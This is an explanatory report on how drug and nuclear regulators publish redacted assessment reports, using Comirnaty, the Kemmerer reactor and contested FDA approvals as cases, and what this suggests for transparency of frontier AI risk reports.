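# Public assessment reports and redacted summaries in drug and nuclear regulation, and what they offer frontier AI

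## What is a public assessment report?

A public assessment report is a regulator's written account of how it judged a product, published with the confidential parts removed. Drug and nuclear regulators both produce such accounts. In both fields, a company must persuade the regulator that its product is safe enough before selling or building it. The company does this by submitting a large file, much of which outsiders cannot read. Without a published account, the people who will take the medicine or live near the reactor would have only the regulator's word that the file was adequate.

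In the European Union, Article 13(3) of Regulation 726/2004 requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the whole Union, to publish its assessment of each one "after deletion of any information of a commercially confidential nature", together with a summary that lay readers can follow. EUPATI's *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)*, a training page for patients, quotes this article and a directive that places much the same duty on national regulators. EMA's *European public assessment report* page uses "EPAR" for everything the agency publishes about how it assessed a medicine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes an "approval package" of its reviewers' memos and letters, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a "safety evaluation".

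### Three layers of document

These reports have different names but the same structure. The company writes a submission, which drug regulators often call a dossier. The regulator's experts write an assessment of that submission. The public gets a version of the assessment with some passages removed.

For example, BioNTech applied to EMA on 30 November 2020 for authorisation of Comirnaty, the COVID-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer. It had already submitted its laboratory and manufacturing data in instalments since early October. The best public figure for the size of such a file comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2023), which gave an expected 450,000 pages for the records behind the FDA's licence for the same vaccine. EMA's dossier may have been a different length, but probably not by an order of magnitude.

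EMA's committee for human medicines appointed two of its experts, Filip Josephson and Jean-Michel Race, to lead the assessment. Each circulated a first report to the committee on 16 December, a joint report followed a day later, and on 21 December the committee recommended a conditional authorisation. Those working reports are the second layer. The third is EMA's *Assessment report* (2021), the text the committee adopted, with information EMA judged commercially confidential removed. It is 140 pages long. If the European company file was about as long as the American one, it had some 3,000 pages for each page of the public report.

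The FDA's papers on the same vaccine show that a public version can be either a redacted original or a newly written summary. *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum* (Wollersheim and Schwartz, 2021) contains the clinical reviewers' own evaluation, completed on 23 August 2021. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Naik, 2021) followed eleven weeks later and gives the review committee chair's explanation of the decision. A redacted original keeps the reviewers' wording and shows where text was removed, while a summary gives readers less idea of what is missing.

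The reactor example is Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1, a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming. TerraPower applied for its construction permit on 28 March 2024. The NRC (2024) listing of the application includes a 1,702-page preliminary safety analysis, a 1,501-page environmental report and an affidavit in which TerraPower asked the agency to keep certain material from the public. King (2025), in *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, explains that the NRC holds a public version of the application and a complete version that only authorised users can open. The staff finished their safety evaluation in November 2025. The document, *Safety Evaluation Related to the U.S. SFR Owner, LLC Construction Permit Application* (Kearney, 2025), is more than 750 pages long.

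For the vaccine, the public could at first read only the regulator's account of the company's file, whereas for the reactor it could read a good part of the file and check the staff's account against it.

Much of the evidence behind a safety finding may never enter even the complete submission, let alone the public version. NuScale, another American reactor company, reported through Business Wire that it had sent the NRC over 12,000 pages for its design application and had made more than 2 million further pages available for the agency's audits. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), staff used the company's electronic reading room for these audits to settle highly technical issues, especially where the design was new or still changing.

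### Why regulators withhold text

Most cuts are made for one of four reasons. The most common is commercial confidentiality, when a passage contains a trade secret or its release would help a competitor. What counts as commercially confidential depends on the legal system, and companies and regulators have fought over it in court. In November 2022 the NRC (2022) wrote to NuScale about the draft of a new application and enclosed its observations in a proprietary and a non-proprietary version. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER, 2023), a critic of the design, counted 99 significant observations in the public version, of which 11 were blacked out completely. All 11 were about accidents and reactor transients (sudden changes in the reactor's operating conditions). The NRC may have had sound commercial grounds for every one of these redactions, but an outside engineer would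 want to check accident behaviour, and readers of the public version could learn only that the staff had 11 concerns about it.

The second reason is personal data, and removing it usually interferes least with an outside check. EMA anonymises trial reports so that nobody can identify the patients. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) hides the names of its own staff. ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Fuel and Core* (2024), on a Rolls-Royce reactor design, has "[Redacted]" in place of the author's name. EMA and the FDA, by contrast, both name the people who led their vaccine reviews. A name lets outsiders ask about expertise and conflicts of interest, but removing it doesn't hide the technical argument.

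Reports may also omit information for security reasons. Under American law, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, reviews applications for power reactors, and its report is made public "except to the extent that security classification prevents disclosure". The committee quotes this rule in its letter on the Kemmerer plant, published by the NRC (2025). King's paper on the same plant mentions in one sentence that the staff consulted the Department of Homeland Security about how vulnerable the site might be to terrorist attack, but it describes no vulnerability.

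The last of the four is unfinished deliberation. A draft is not yet the agency's view, and officials tend to write more frankly when they do not expect their drafts to be published. If a company withdraws its application before EMA's committee has adopted an assessment report, EMA publishes none, even if its experts have already drafted one. The NRC is less strict and publishes some drafts. In November 2025, Sutton sent draft chapters to the advisory committee, some of them marked non-public, and warned that managers and lawyers still had to review them and that the text could change (Sutton 2025, *Draft Safety Evaluations for the Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1*). But the NRC also released a draft chapter to the public, with a notice that it did not represent an official agency position. When some of its staff disagreed with parts of the NuScale evaluation, the NRC included public versions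 of their written dissents in the same package as the evaluation.

Occasionally an omission fits none of these. In November 2021 EMA extended Comirnaty's authorisation while a trial was still running. Participants and doctors in that trial were not supposed to know who had received what, so EMA's *Assessment report on extension of marketing authorisation* (2021) leaves out certain details to protect the blinding and avoid damaging the trial that was producing the evidence.

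### Publication and release on request

Some documents come out as a matter of course. Others come out only when somebody asks, and sometimes only when somebody sues.

EMA tends to publish documents without waiting for requests. According to the EMA guide to its own publications, last updated in July 2025, it publishes the assessment report about two weeks after the European Commission's decision on a medicine, and the company's clinical study reports (the full accounts of its trials) about two months after the decision. Other non-confidential documents are available to anyone on request.

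The FDA's handling of the file on Comirnaty, Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, shows how slow release on request can be. A group named Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law on access to government documents. It had a strong claim, because the FDA's own regulation, as quoted in the Department of Justice's (2023) summary of *Pub. Health & Med. Pros. for Transparency v. FDA*, makes safety and effectiveness data "immediately available for public disclosure" once the agency has licensed a product, barring extraordinary circumstances. The FDA proposed to release 500 pages a month, which for 450,000 pages means 75 years. Fierce Pharma's *FDA must hit the gas on FOIA request tied to Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine* reported that Judge Mark Pittman ordered 55,000 pages a month instead, enough to finish in about eight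 months. When the group later requested the records on Moderna's vaccine and on Pfizer's for adolescents, the FDA proposed a schedule of at least 23.5 years. Pittman remarked that "stale information is of little value" and gave the agency until June 2025.

Still, the FDA faced a real difficulty, because officials have to go through a file before they release it. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Informed Consent Action Network v. FDA* (2024), the first order required at least 90,000 pages a month from July to November 2023, and meeting the second order's June 2025 deadline would take at least 230,000 a month. The agency had to hire people and reassign existing staff. A right to request documents is worth much less when the file is enormous and nobody prepared it for publication.

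A regulator can also let outsiders see sensitive material under conditions, without publishing it. For Kemmerer, the NRC issued an order setting out how people who wanted to take part in a hearing could get access to sensitive but unclassified information, but nobody petitioned for a hearing.

### Before or after the decision

A reader who finds a mistake before the decision is made can still hope to change that decision, but afterwards they can only press for a correction or a withdrawal.

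Drug regulators mostly publish after they have evaluated a medicine. While EMA is evaluating a new medicine, its monthly list gives only the substance's name and therapeutic area. EMA publishes a short summary after its committee gives an opinion, and the full report after the European Commission's decision. Nuclear regulators release information earlier. The NRC (2024) announced that TerraPower's application was open to public inspection on 10 April 2024, thirteen days after the company filed it and well over a year before the staff reached a conclusion. In Britain, regulators assess a reactor design in steps and report after each one. ONR published a summary of its findings on the Rolls-Royce design after the second of three steps, and the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec International SMR-300* (2026) summarised findings on an American design at the same stage in March 2026.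 Natural Resources Wales' *Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor design completes second step of regulatory assessment* explains that anyone may ask the company questions about the design throughout the Rolls-Royce assessment, and that the regulators take account of the answers.

At Kemmerer, early publication of the staff's evaluation let a critic make a precise objection, based on the staff's own words, before the permit was decided. The plant relies on "functional containment", a set of barriers that together hold in radioactive material, in place of the usual massive containment building. The staff wrote that they had not reached a final determination on whether this was adequate, because the design was still preliminary, and would confirm it at the operating-licence stage. Wyoming Public Media (2025) reported in early December that Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists,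 objected that this would be too late, because adding a physical containment would be utterly impractical once construction had begun. The NRC has a partial answer, since a construction permit does not in itself approve the safety of any design feature, and the advisory committee had already marked functional containment for special attention at the next stage. That answer addresses the legal question better than the engineering problem. The commission later granted the permit, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* reports.

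The regimes differ in one further respect, which is who holds the black pen.

| Regime | Document | Author | Timing | Who decides on redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines | Assessment report, part of the EPAR | EMA's committee | About 2 weeks after the decision | EMA |
| US medicines | Approval package | FDA reviewers | After approval | FDA |
| EU high-risk medical devices | Summary of safety and clinical performance | Manufacturer | After certification | Manufacturer chooses the content; a certification body checks it |
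| US reactors | Application and safety evaluation | Company; NRC staff | Both before the permit decision | NRC, on the company's request |
| UK reactor designs | Step reports | ONR and environmental regulators | After each step, before final acceptance | The regulators |
| Frontier AI | Risk report | Developer | Depends on the developer and any law that applies | Mainly the developer |

### Safety cases and AI risk reports

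In many safety-critical industries, companies present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Nuclear assessors use a similar structure, and ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* lists "Claim, Argument and Evidence" among its terms. A risk report is an AI developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose, and it may follow the form of a safety case more or less closely.

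Suppose a developer uses test results to argue that its model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to help anyone make a biological weapon. Publishing the tests in full might reveal dangerous information or how the company builds its models, so the developer redacts them. The remaining argument may look sound. But if it is wrong, the tests could well be the reason. Perhaps they were too easy to pass or missed a critical step, and an outside biologist who would notice this cannot see them. Drug and nuclear regulators face the same difficulty, but their own staff can read the confidential file. When an AI developer writes and redacts its own argument, no outsider sees the full version unless the developer allows it or the law requires it.

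## What does the European Medicines Agency publish about a medicine?

Article 13(3) of Regulation 726/2004 (European Union, 2004) requires EMA to publish its committee's report "immediately", after deleting commercially confidential information. The article leaves EMA a lot of discretion because it doesn't define that information or set a minimum level of detail for what remains. It also doesn't require EMA to publish drafts of the report.

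The practice is older than this law. According to EMA's *Transparency*, the agency has published EPARs since its formation in 1995.

### From the first draft to the published report

A standard evaluation takes up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. Two experts, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead it. The blank template for their first report, EMA's *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2021), is 109 pages long. The regulation also lets the committee check the company's file by having an official laboratory test the medicine and by requiring a factory inspection, which may be unannounced.

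The timetable in *European Medicines Agency pre-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026) shows that the company applying can follow the agency's reasoning as it develops, while the public mostly has to wait until the assessment ends.

| Day | Document | Who receives it at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | The rapporteurs' first assessment reports | Committee, EMA and company |
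| 100 | Comments from other committee members | Committee and EMA |
| 120 | List of questions, with the committee's conclusions so far | Company |
| 157 | Joint report on the company's answers | Committee, EMA and company |
| 180 | List of outstanding issues, if any remain | Company |
| By 210 | Opinion and final assessment report | Company, European Commission and member states; the public gets a short summary of the opinion |
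| About 2 weeks after the Commission's decision on day 277 | EPAR | Everyone |

Between days 80 and 120, other committee members peer-review the rapporteurs' reports. They judge the reports' quality and look especially at points where the two rapporteurs disagree. Their comments do not go to the company or the public.

EMA sends the day-80 reports to the company "for information only" and warns that they do not represent the committee's position. That is a reasonable argument against publishing them, because a provisional doubt about a medicine could easily frighten patients for nothing. But without publication, outside scientists with relevant evidence don't know which points are in dispute, while the company learns early and can prepare its answers. The public will read about a day-80 objection only if the final report mentions it. EMA does publish its committees' agendas and minutes, which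 give outsiders some idea of what the members discussed.

A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. The committee then appoints different rapporteurs, who may use only the scientific data the committee had when it adopted the first opinion. The public assessment report covers both rounds, so readers can compare two judgements of the same evidence.

EMA finalises the EPAR by day 277, in consultation with the rapporteurs, the committee and the company. At this stage the company can propose deletions, and EMA decides which to accept. Barbui, Baschirotto and Cipriani (2011), in *EMA must improve the quality of its clinical trial reports*, described the EPAR as "written in agreement with the industry". This is probably too strong for the scientific judgement, since the committee adopts its opinion and assessment report about two months before the consultation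 ends. It is more accurate for the deletions, where the company is the only outside party in the discussion and has a commercial interest in the result.

In responding to comments on its draft rules for deletions, EMA argued that assessors can clearly distinguish "general description" from "details" in an assessment report. A report could then presumably explain how a company purifies its active substance but leave out the exact temperatures. This would reveal little to competitors, but it would also tell outside experts less, and some errors can only be found in the details. The current guidance, issued jointly by EMA and the network of national medicines agencies (HMA/EMA, 2024), follows the structure of the company's dossier and covers personal data as well as commercial information. *A common EU approach to data transparency in medicine regulation*, published by EMA, presents the guidance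 as a comprehensive overhaul.

Under the procedure that EMA (2014) adopted for the lay summary, the agency drafts the text and sends it to a patients' or consumers' organisation for review, then to the two rapporteurs. The company gets a copy "for information" after their comments have gone in. The company therefore has a weaker formal role in the summary, which is two or three pages long and might be all that most people read, than in the full report.

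### What the EPAR contains

The documents in an EPAR serve different readers. The medicine overview explains in questions and answers why the EU approved the medicine and how people should use it, and EMA publishes it in every official EU language. The approved product information includes the summary of product characteristics, for doctors and pharmacists, and the package leaflet, for patients. The public assessment report contains the scientific argument. A procedural history lists what has happened to the authorisation since it was granted.

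Few patients will see most of these documents. *European Public Assessment Reports (EPAR)*, a table of the documents and where readers find them, notes that the leaflet is the only one with information on a medicine's value that patients readily have to hand. Health professionals often read the summary of product characteristics in national databases or prescribing software, without visiting EMA's website. Anyone who wants the reasoning has to find the assessment report on that website.

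EMA has added to the set over the years, for example by publishing more of the risk management plan. In this plan, a company lists the important risks of its medicine and the steps it will take to reduce them. It also lists the information that is still missing, which matters to an outside critic because it shows what the company itself says it doesn't yet know. In October 2021, EMA published only a summary of the plan. Since 2023, it has published the main body of every new or updated plan, together with the annexes on following up side effects and on extra measures to reduce risk.

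### Benefits, risks and disagreement

Near the end of an assessment report, the committee weighs benefits against risks in a standard order. It describes the favourable effects, the uncertainties about them, the unfavourable effects, and the uncertainties about those. An effects table lists the results for the treatment and control groups beside a comment on the strength of the evidence.

The main benefit in the report on Comirnaty was 95% efficacy against COVID-19. Eight of about 18,000 vaccinated participants had caught the disease, against 162 in a placebo group of similar size. The committee noted that the trial had not shown how long the protection would last or whether the vaccine prevented infection without symptoms, and that there had been too few severe cases to measure protection against severe disease precisely. Facial paralysis was among the possible risks, since four vaccinated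 participants had developed it and nobody in the placebo group had. The typical participant had been followed for only about two months after the second dose. The committee still judged the balance favourable, on condition that the company supplied more data, including the final report of the trial.

This format helps critics because it presents each claim with its weak points. A reader who thinks two months of follow-up was too short already has the figure and can go straight to arguing about whether the benefit justified the risk. But an outsider needs the underlying data to find an uncertainty that the committee missed.

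The committee recommended Comirnaty by consensus. When its members cannot agree, the regulation requires the opinion to include the majority's position and any divergent positions, with the grounds for each. EMA annexes the divergent positions to the public assessment report, for new medicines and for new uses of existing ones. Barbui and colleagues noted in 2011 that critics were still calling for these reports to record whether a drug had passed by majority vote and why the minority had opposed it.

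A written dissent is probably more useful to outsiders than almost any other part of the report, because it comes from an expert who had access to the confidential file and shows where the argument may be weakest. A vote count alone would show that somebody objected, but not what to check. Readers can also look into both the dissenters and the majority, because EMA publishes its committee members' CVs and declarations of interests.

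### How well EPARs report the evidence

Barbui and colleagues found that EPARs poorly and inconsistently documented the results of phase III trials, the large late-stage trials on which most approvals depend. If the account of the main trial is unclear, an outsider can't test the conclusion the committee drew from it. EMA has partly addressed this problem by publishing companies' clinical study reports, which it began doing in October 2016. But those reports can be thousands of pages long, so a doctor with only an hour to read still depends on the EPAR.

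Better numbers are available for one kind of evidence, patient-reported outcomes, which are results that come directly from patients, such as how much pain they feel or how well they can get through the day. In *The Assessment of Patient-Reported Outcomes for the Authorisation of Medicines in Europe*, Meregaglia, Malandrini and colleagues (2023) searched for keywords such as "quality of life" and "questionnaire" in the EPARs of all 497 medicines that the EU authorised between 2017 and 2022 and that were still authorised when they collected the list. They recorded each outcome and the instrument used to measure it.

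Patient-reported outcomes appeared in 240 of the EPARs, or 48%. The share was 62% without generics and biosimilars (copies of existing medicines, which go through shorter procedures). It was 92% for skin diseases and 15% for infectious diseases, and showed no clear trend over the six years.

The 48% can't be read as a measure of bad reporting, because Meregaglia and colleagues worked from the EPARs alone and couldn't tell whether the company never measured a missing outcome or the assessors left it out. For an antibiotic, a laboratory test may be a better measure than patients' reports. Assessors may also have had good reasons to give patient-reported results little space. EMA complained in 2014 that such results in confirmatory cancer trials were often uninformative because of poorly defined objectives, weak questionnaires or missing data.

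They also found an omission that is harder to excuse. In 229 (28%) of the 816 pairs of outcome and instrument they identified, the EPAR named the questionnaire without specifying what it was supposed to measure. A specialist may recognise the questionnaire and know what it measures, but other readers will see that patients' scores went up or down without knowing what improved.

Regulators can also judge this type of evidence differently, which makes a clear account of their reasoning more valuable. Meregaglia and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 75 products that both EMA and the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. EMA had accepted at least one claim based on patients' reports for 35 of them, and the FDA for 14. The two agencies agreed on the exact type of claim less than 12% of the time. They had presumably seen many of the same trials, so differences in how they judged those trials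 must explain much of the gap.

The product information, which is what doctors and patients actually read, also omits some of the evidence in the assessment report. For 98 of 140 non-cancer uses of new medicines that EMA recommended between 2018 and 2022, the assessment report contained patient-reported data from the main trials. The product information included a statement about the results for only 63 of those 98.

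Some of this filtering is sensible. When a patient-reported outcome was the primary endpoint, the main result the trial was designed to test, it reached the product information in all 24 cases. Secondary results are often less reliable, and a leaflet full of them could mislead people. But of the 64 uses whose product information included any statement about patient-reported outcomes, 60 had one describing a benefit, and only two had one reporting that the treatment had failed to help. A patient who reads only the leaflet may therefore get a more favourable impression than a researcher who reads the assessment report, even if every sentence in the leaflet is true.

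### Following a medicine after authorisation

EMA keeps adding to an EPAR while the medicine is on the market. When a company wins approval for a new use, EMA publishes another assessment report, redacted under the same rule as the first. The procedural history summarises all changes since the original authorisation, including many without their own published assessment report.

These updates matter most for questions that the committee left open at the start. EMA often approves a medicine on the understanding that the company will carry out further safety studies, some of which are a legal condition of the authorisation. An outsider has to find out how these studies ended to judge whether the committee was right to accept an uncertainty.

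It is surprisingly difficult to find out from EMA's public sources what regulators concluded from a safety study. Of 54 safety studies on centrally authorised medicines that finished between 2012 and 2020, the procedural histories listed 45 but summarised the regulators' comments for only 17. All of EMA's public sources together gave a regulatory outcome for 26, just under half. Many of these outcomes were too vague to be much use. A typical entry recorded an "update of RMP" (the risk management plan) without explaining what had changed or why, so a reader could not tell whether the medicine now looked safer or more dangerous.

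Across a wider group of 84 studies, which included medicines authorised by individual countries, the share with an outcome in public sources rose from 25% for studies completed in 2012–2014 to 56% for those completed in 2018–2020. Publishing full risk management plans should help further, because readers can now see which studies a company promised. Matching those studies to their results is still difficult, partly because regulatory documents rarely give a study's number in the EU's public register of such studies. All 84 studies had a number, but it appeared in the regulatory documents for only five of them. For the rest, a reader had to search by title, acronym or protocol number, which worked only if the regulators had used the same one. Putting the register number in every document would take EMA very little work and would reveal nothing confidential.

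## What does the US Food and Drug Administration publish when it approves a drug?

The FDA has traditionally published the papers its individual reviewers wrote about the drug, including those in which they disagreed with each other or with their managers. American law calls this collection an "action package for approval". EMA instead publishes one assessment report in its committee's name.

### What the package contains

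Staff from several disciplines review each application. A medical reviewer assesses whether the company's trials show that the drug benefits patients, and what harms participants suffered. A statistician checks the design of the trials and reruns the main analyses on the company's patient data. Pharmacologists and toxicologists review the animal studies and what the body does to the drug, and chemists review how the company makes it. Traditionally, each discipline has written its own review, and a summary review combines their conclusions. The officials who make the decision explain it in a memo. The package also includes the labelling and some of the FDA's letters to the company and minutes of their meetings.

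Much of this material appears nowhere else. *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration* (Herder, Morten and Doshi, 2020) cites details of trial protocols, complete sets of outcomes and side effects, and the FDA's analysis of a trial alongside the company's analysis of the same data. Readers can see where the two analyses differ, which a journal article by the company's researchers won't normally show. But Herder and colleagues also concede that the volume of the reviews has at times made important safety information hard to find.

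Matching an approval package to its trials can also be difficult. Ulrich and Lurie (2025), in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*, checked 14 randomly selected approvals from April 2024 to February 2025 and found trial registration numbers in the documents for only nine. European readers have similar trouble tracing safety studies, and both problems would be easy to fix.

### What the law requires

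Congress made publication mandatory in 2007, after a series of regulatory failures, including ones involving the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra. Under title 21, section 355(l) of the U.S. Code (2020), the FDA must post the package within 30 days of approving a drug whose active ingredient is new. For any other drug, the 30 days start only when the agency receives a third request for the package under the Freedom of Information Act. The law also sets a 48-hour deadline for posting the summary review, unless the FDA needs to redact it.

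The summary review must give the conclusions of every reviewing discipline and record critical disagreements, with the company or within the review team, and how the team resolved them. If someone doesn't agree with the conclusions, the review must explain why. A division or office director who disagrees with the summary review must write a separate review or an addendum. The package names every FDA employee who took part in the decision and consents to being named.

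Another clause, which Herder and colleagues quote, treats a scientific review as the reviewer's own work and says it "shall not be altered by management or the reviewer once final". This stops a manager from rewriting an inconvenient finding after the reviewer has finished. It gives less protection while the review is a draft, and none if the reviewer never writes a separate review.

### Two approvals that divided the staff

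Two of the best-known disputes inside the FDA concerned accelerated approval. This pathway lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to confirm the benefit in further trials. In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the US health department's Office of Inspector General examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about the FDA's use of the pathway for three of them.

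Eteplirsen, from Sarepta Therapeutics, is a drug for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Sarepta's main evidence that the drug helped patients came from a study of only 12 boys. In muscle samples from 12 patients in a later study, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of normal to 0.44% after 48 weeks.

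The review team opposed approval, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them in 2016. Woodcock judged that even a small increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to help. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, thought the increase was far too small, since patients with milder forms of the disease have much more dystrophin. He appealed within the agency. Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, shared his doubts about the evidence, but Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock.

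A doctor could have learned from the drug's label how little dystrophin the patients had gained. The package also showed that the staff who had studied the data most closely had opposed approval, and why. It included Borio's account of Woodcock's concern that, without approval, Sarepta might run out of money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs. An outsider judging the decision would want to know this, because a company's finances are not evidence that its drug works.

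In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease, although its outside advisers had voted that the evidence was inadequate. Biogen had run two nearly identical trials and stopped both in 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Fuller data showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than patients on placebo in one trial and 2% more in the other.

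Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, concluded that these conflicting results were not substantial evidence that the drug worked. His clinical colleagues gave more weight to the successful trial. The FDA instead based its approval on the drug's removal of amyloid plaque from the brain.

The FDA had already released Massie's criticism for the advisers' meeting in November 2020. The package, posted about two weeks after the approval, revealed that senior officials had turned to accelerated approval in spring 2021 and that Sylva Collins, who headed the biostatistics office, had opposed that as well. The outside advisers had never voted on whether removing plaque was a good enough reason to approve the drug.

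Both dissents gave outsiders the figures they needed to judge the approval for themselves, but they don't prove that the dissenters were right. Nobody knew for certain how much dystrophin a patient needs, and Woodcock could reasonably give more weight than Unger to the lack of alternatives. Neither dissent stopped the approval. The law requires the FDA to publish disagreements among its staff, but its managers can still overrule the dissenters.

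### One review in place of several

In June 2019 the FDA announced that it was replacing the separate reviews with an integrated review, which reviewers from the different disciplines write together and organise around the main issues in the application. The agency wanted to make its assessment of benefits and risks clearer and to explain its approvals better. FDA slides on the wider reform also give the need to simplify the process as one reason for it.

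The new format has some merit, because in the old one a reader might have to compare several accounts of the same trial, written by people who had each looked at part of the evidence. A side effect that appeared in both animals and patients could easily end up in two documents, with nobody explaining the connection.

Herder and colleagues object that the new format leaves out detail researchers depend on and each reviewer's own view on whether the FDA should approve the drug. Herder and Doshi organised a public comment against the change, which 54 academics and researchers signed. They also doubted that busy doctors would read the reviews in either format, so the change might help doctors very little while depriving researchers of a lot of useful information.

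The change may also conflict with the 2007 law. Herder and colleagues argue that a single joint assessment might not satisfy the duty to publish the conclusions of all disciplines, and that playing down a disagreement when drafting the assessment could be unlawful. They noted in 2020 that no court had ruled on this.

Groups from across the drug industry also asked the FDA to keep its detailed memos and the opinions of individual assessors, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Doc*. The companies and their critics had different reasons, but companies usually ask for less disclosure, so their support suggests that the individual reviews posed little threat to trade secrets.

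Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, tried to find out whether individual reviews still existed alongside the joint ones. The package for Balversa, a bladder cancer drug, contained one multidiscipline review. In October 2019 the group requested any documents by individual reviewers that had contributed to it. The FDA didn't respond, so Public Citizen sued. The agency then said it had no such records, and Public Citizen dropped the case.

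Herder and colleagues found the same gap in the package for Dovato, an HIV drug and the first drug with an integrated review. The FDA had published no separate reviews because its staff had written none, so a right to see the agency's documents would not have filled the gap.

In October 2020 the FDA discussed the template at a public workshop and published the transcript, *Implementation of the Integrated Assessment of Marketing Applications and Integrated Review Documentation* (2020). The outside participants included a doctor from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and a legal scholar from Harvard Medical School. The agency has kept the template. Ulrich and Lurie report that it defends this mainly by saying the template makes the documents easier to navigate and helps people understand approvals.

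That is a good answer to complaints about length, but it doesn't really address the loss of individual judgements. The FDA must still by law record disagreements, but in a joint review a dissenter has to agree on the wording with the colleagues who disagree. Massie could set out the case against aducanumab at length because the statisticians still had their own review. Herder and colleagues would keep the individual reviews and add better summaries on top. This would take more staff time, but it would serve both doctors who have only a few minutes to read and researchers who can spend weeks on the details.

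The FDA's drug centre also now posts the minutes of mid- and late-cycle meetings with companies, and certain letters, only if someone asks for them, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*. The centre said it was prioritising the most scientifically meaningful documents so that it could post them promptly. But without the minutes, outsiders will find it harder to see whether the FDA raised a problem early and later dropped it.

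### The clinical study report pilot

The package contains the FDA's analysis of the company's trials, but not the company's full reports of them, which are called clinical study reports. In January 2018 the agency began a voluntary pilot to publish parts of these reports for up to nine newly approved drugs. For each pivotal trial, the FDA (2018) planned to post the main body of the report, the protocol with its amendments and the statistical analysis plan. The plan left out the complete listings of patient data and the full accounts of individual patients' side effects.

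Only one company, Janssen, took part in the pilot. Its report on the single pivotal trial of Erleada, a prostate cancer drug, ran to 1,062 pages, according to Pink Sheet's *Erleada Clinical Study Report Is First Release In Drug Review Transparency Pilot*. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, judged in *An Open Letter in Response to the FDA’s Public Comment Request* that the report contained substantially more than a journal article would. Brennan (2020) reported in *FDA Ends CSR Pilot, Plots New Approach for Disclosing Study Reports* that the FDA ended the pilot on 26 March 2020.

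The main reason was that companies didn't want to join. The FDA had made publication voluntary, and a company gains little by giving its competitors and critics a thousand pages. The FDA had also considered building on what EMA already published, but Ulrich and Lurie explain that it ran into inconsistent data and redaction requirements, particularly on privacy. Publishing clinical data was clearly workable, since by April 2021 EMA had released it for 147 products and Canada's regulator for 73.

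As its clinical study report (CSR) pilot failed, the FDA considered putting its effort into integrated reviews instead, according to *FDA Plots Shift Away From CSR Pilot*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. For outside researchers who wanted to check the FDA's reasoning against the trial report, integrated reviews were a poor substitute.

### How the package compares with an EPAR

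| | FDA approval package | EPAR |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Often several hundred pages, spread over many files | One main report (140 pages for Comirnaty) and several shorter documents |
| Named authors | Everyone who took part in the decision and consents | The experts who led the assessment |
| Visible dissent | Disagreements within the review team, and between staff and managers | Divergent positions of committee members |
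| Reanalysis of data | FDA statisticians' own analyses of patient data, beside the company's | Mostly the company's analyses, with the assessors' criticisms |

The FDA's package reveals more about dissent than the EMA's publications, which show only who remained unconvinced at the end. The package can show disagreements among the people who did the detailed work, especially where reviewers wrote separately.

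The FDA publishes a second analysis of the trial, but not the company's full report. EMA publishes the full report but usually has no second analysis to go with it, so a researcher studying a drug that both agencies have approved should read both sets of documents.

### Publication in 2026

The FDA still posts packages for new drugs but, unlike the EMA, does not consistently publish its assessment when it approves a new use for an existing drug. Ulrich and Lurie want the FDA to post packages for new uses upon approval too, though they acknowledge the work involved. In the 2024 financial year, companies submitted 257 applications to add to existing approvals, compared with 117 for new products. The agency has since lost nearly 20% of its employees to government cuts, probably including some who handle information requests.

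Drug companies, whose fees fund much of the FDA's work, pressed for faster publication while negotiating the terms of the next fee programme in early 2026. They first asked the agency to post every package within 30 days of approval, but the FDA objected that redacting and posting the documents was a lot of work. According to the FDA (2026) minutes of a meeting on 27 January, the companies then limited their request to new uses and similar changes, with a deadline of six months for priority applications and 12 months for standard ones. On 5 February the FDA (2026) offered only to prioritise posting packages for priority applications at 12 months, so a reader might wait a year for the reasoning behind a new use that doctors were already prescribing.

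In October 2026 the FDA announced in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that it intended to "maximize disclosure". Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that by mid-November the agency appeared to have paused publishing rejection letters.

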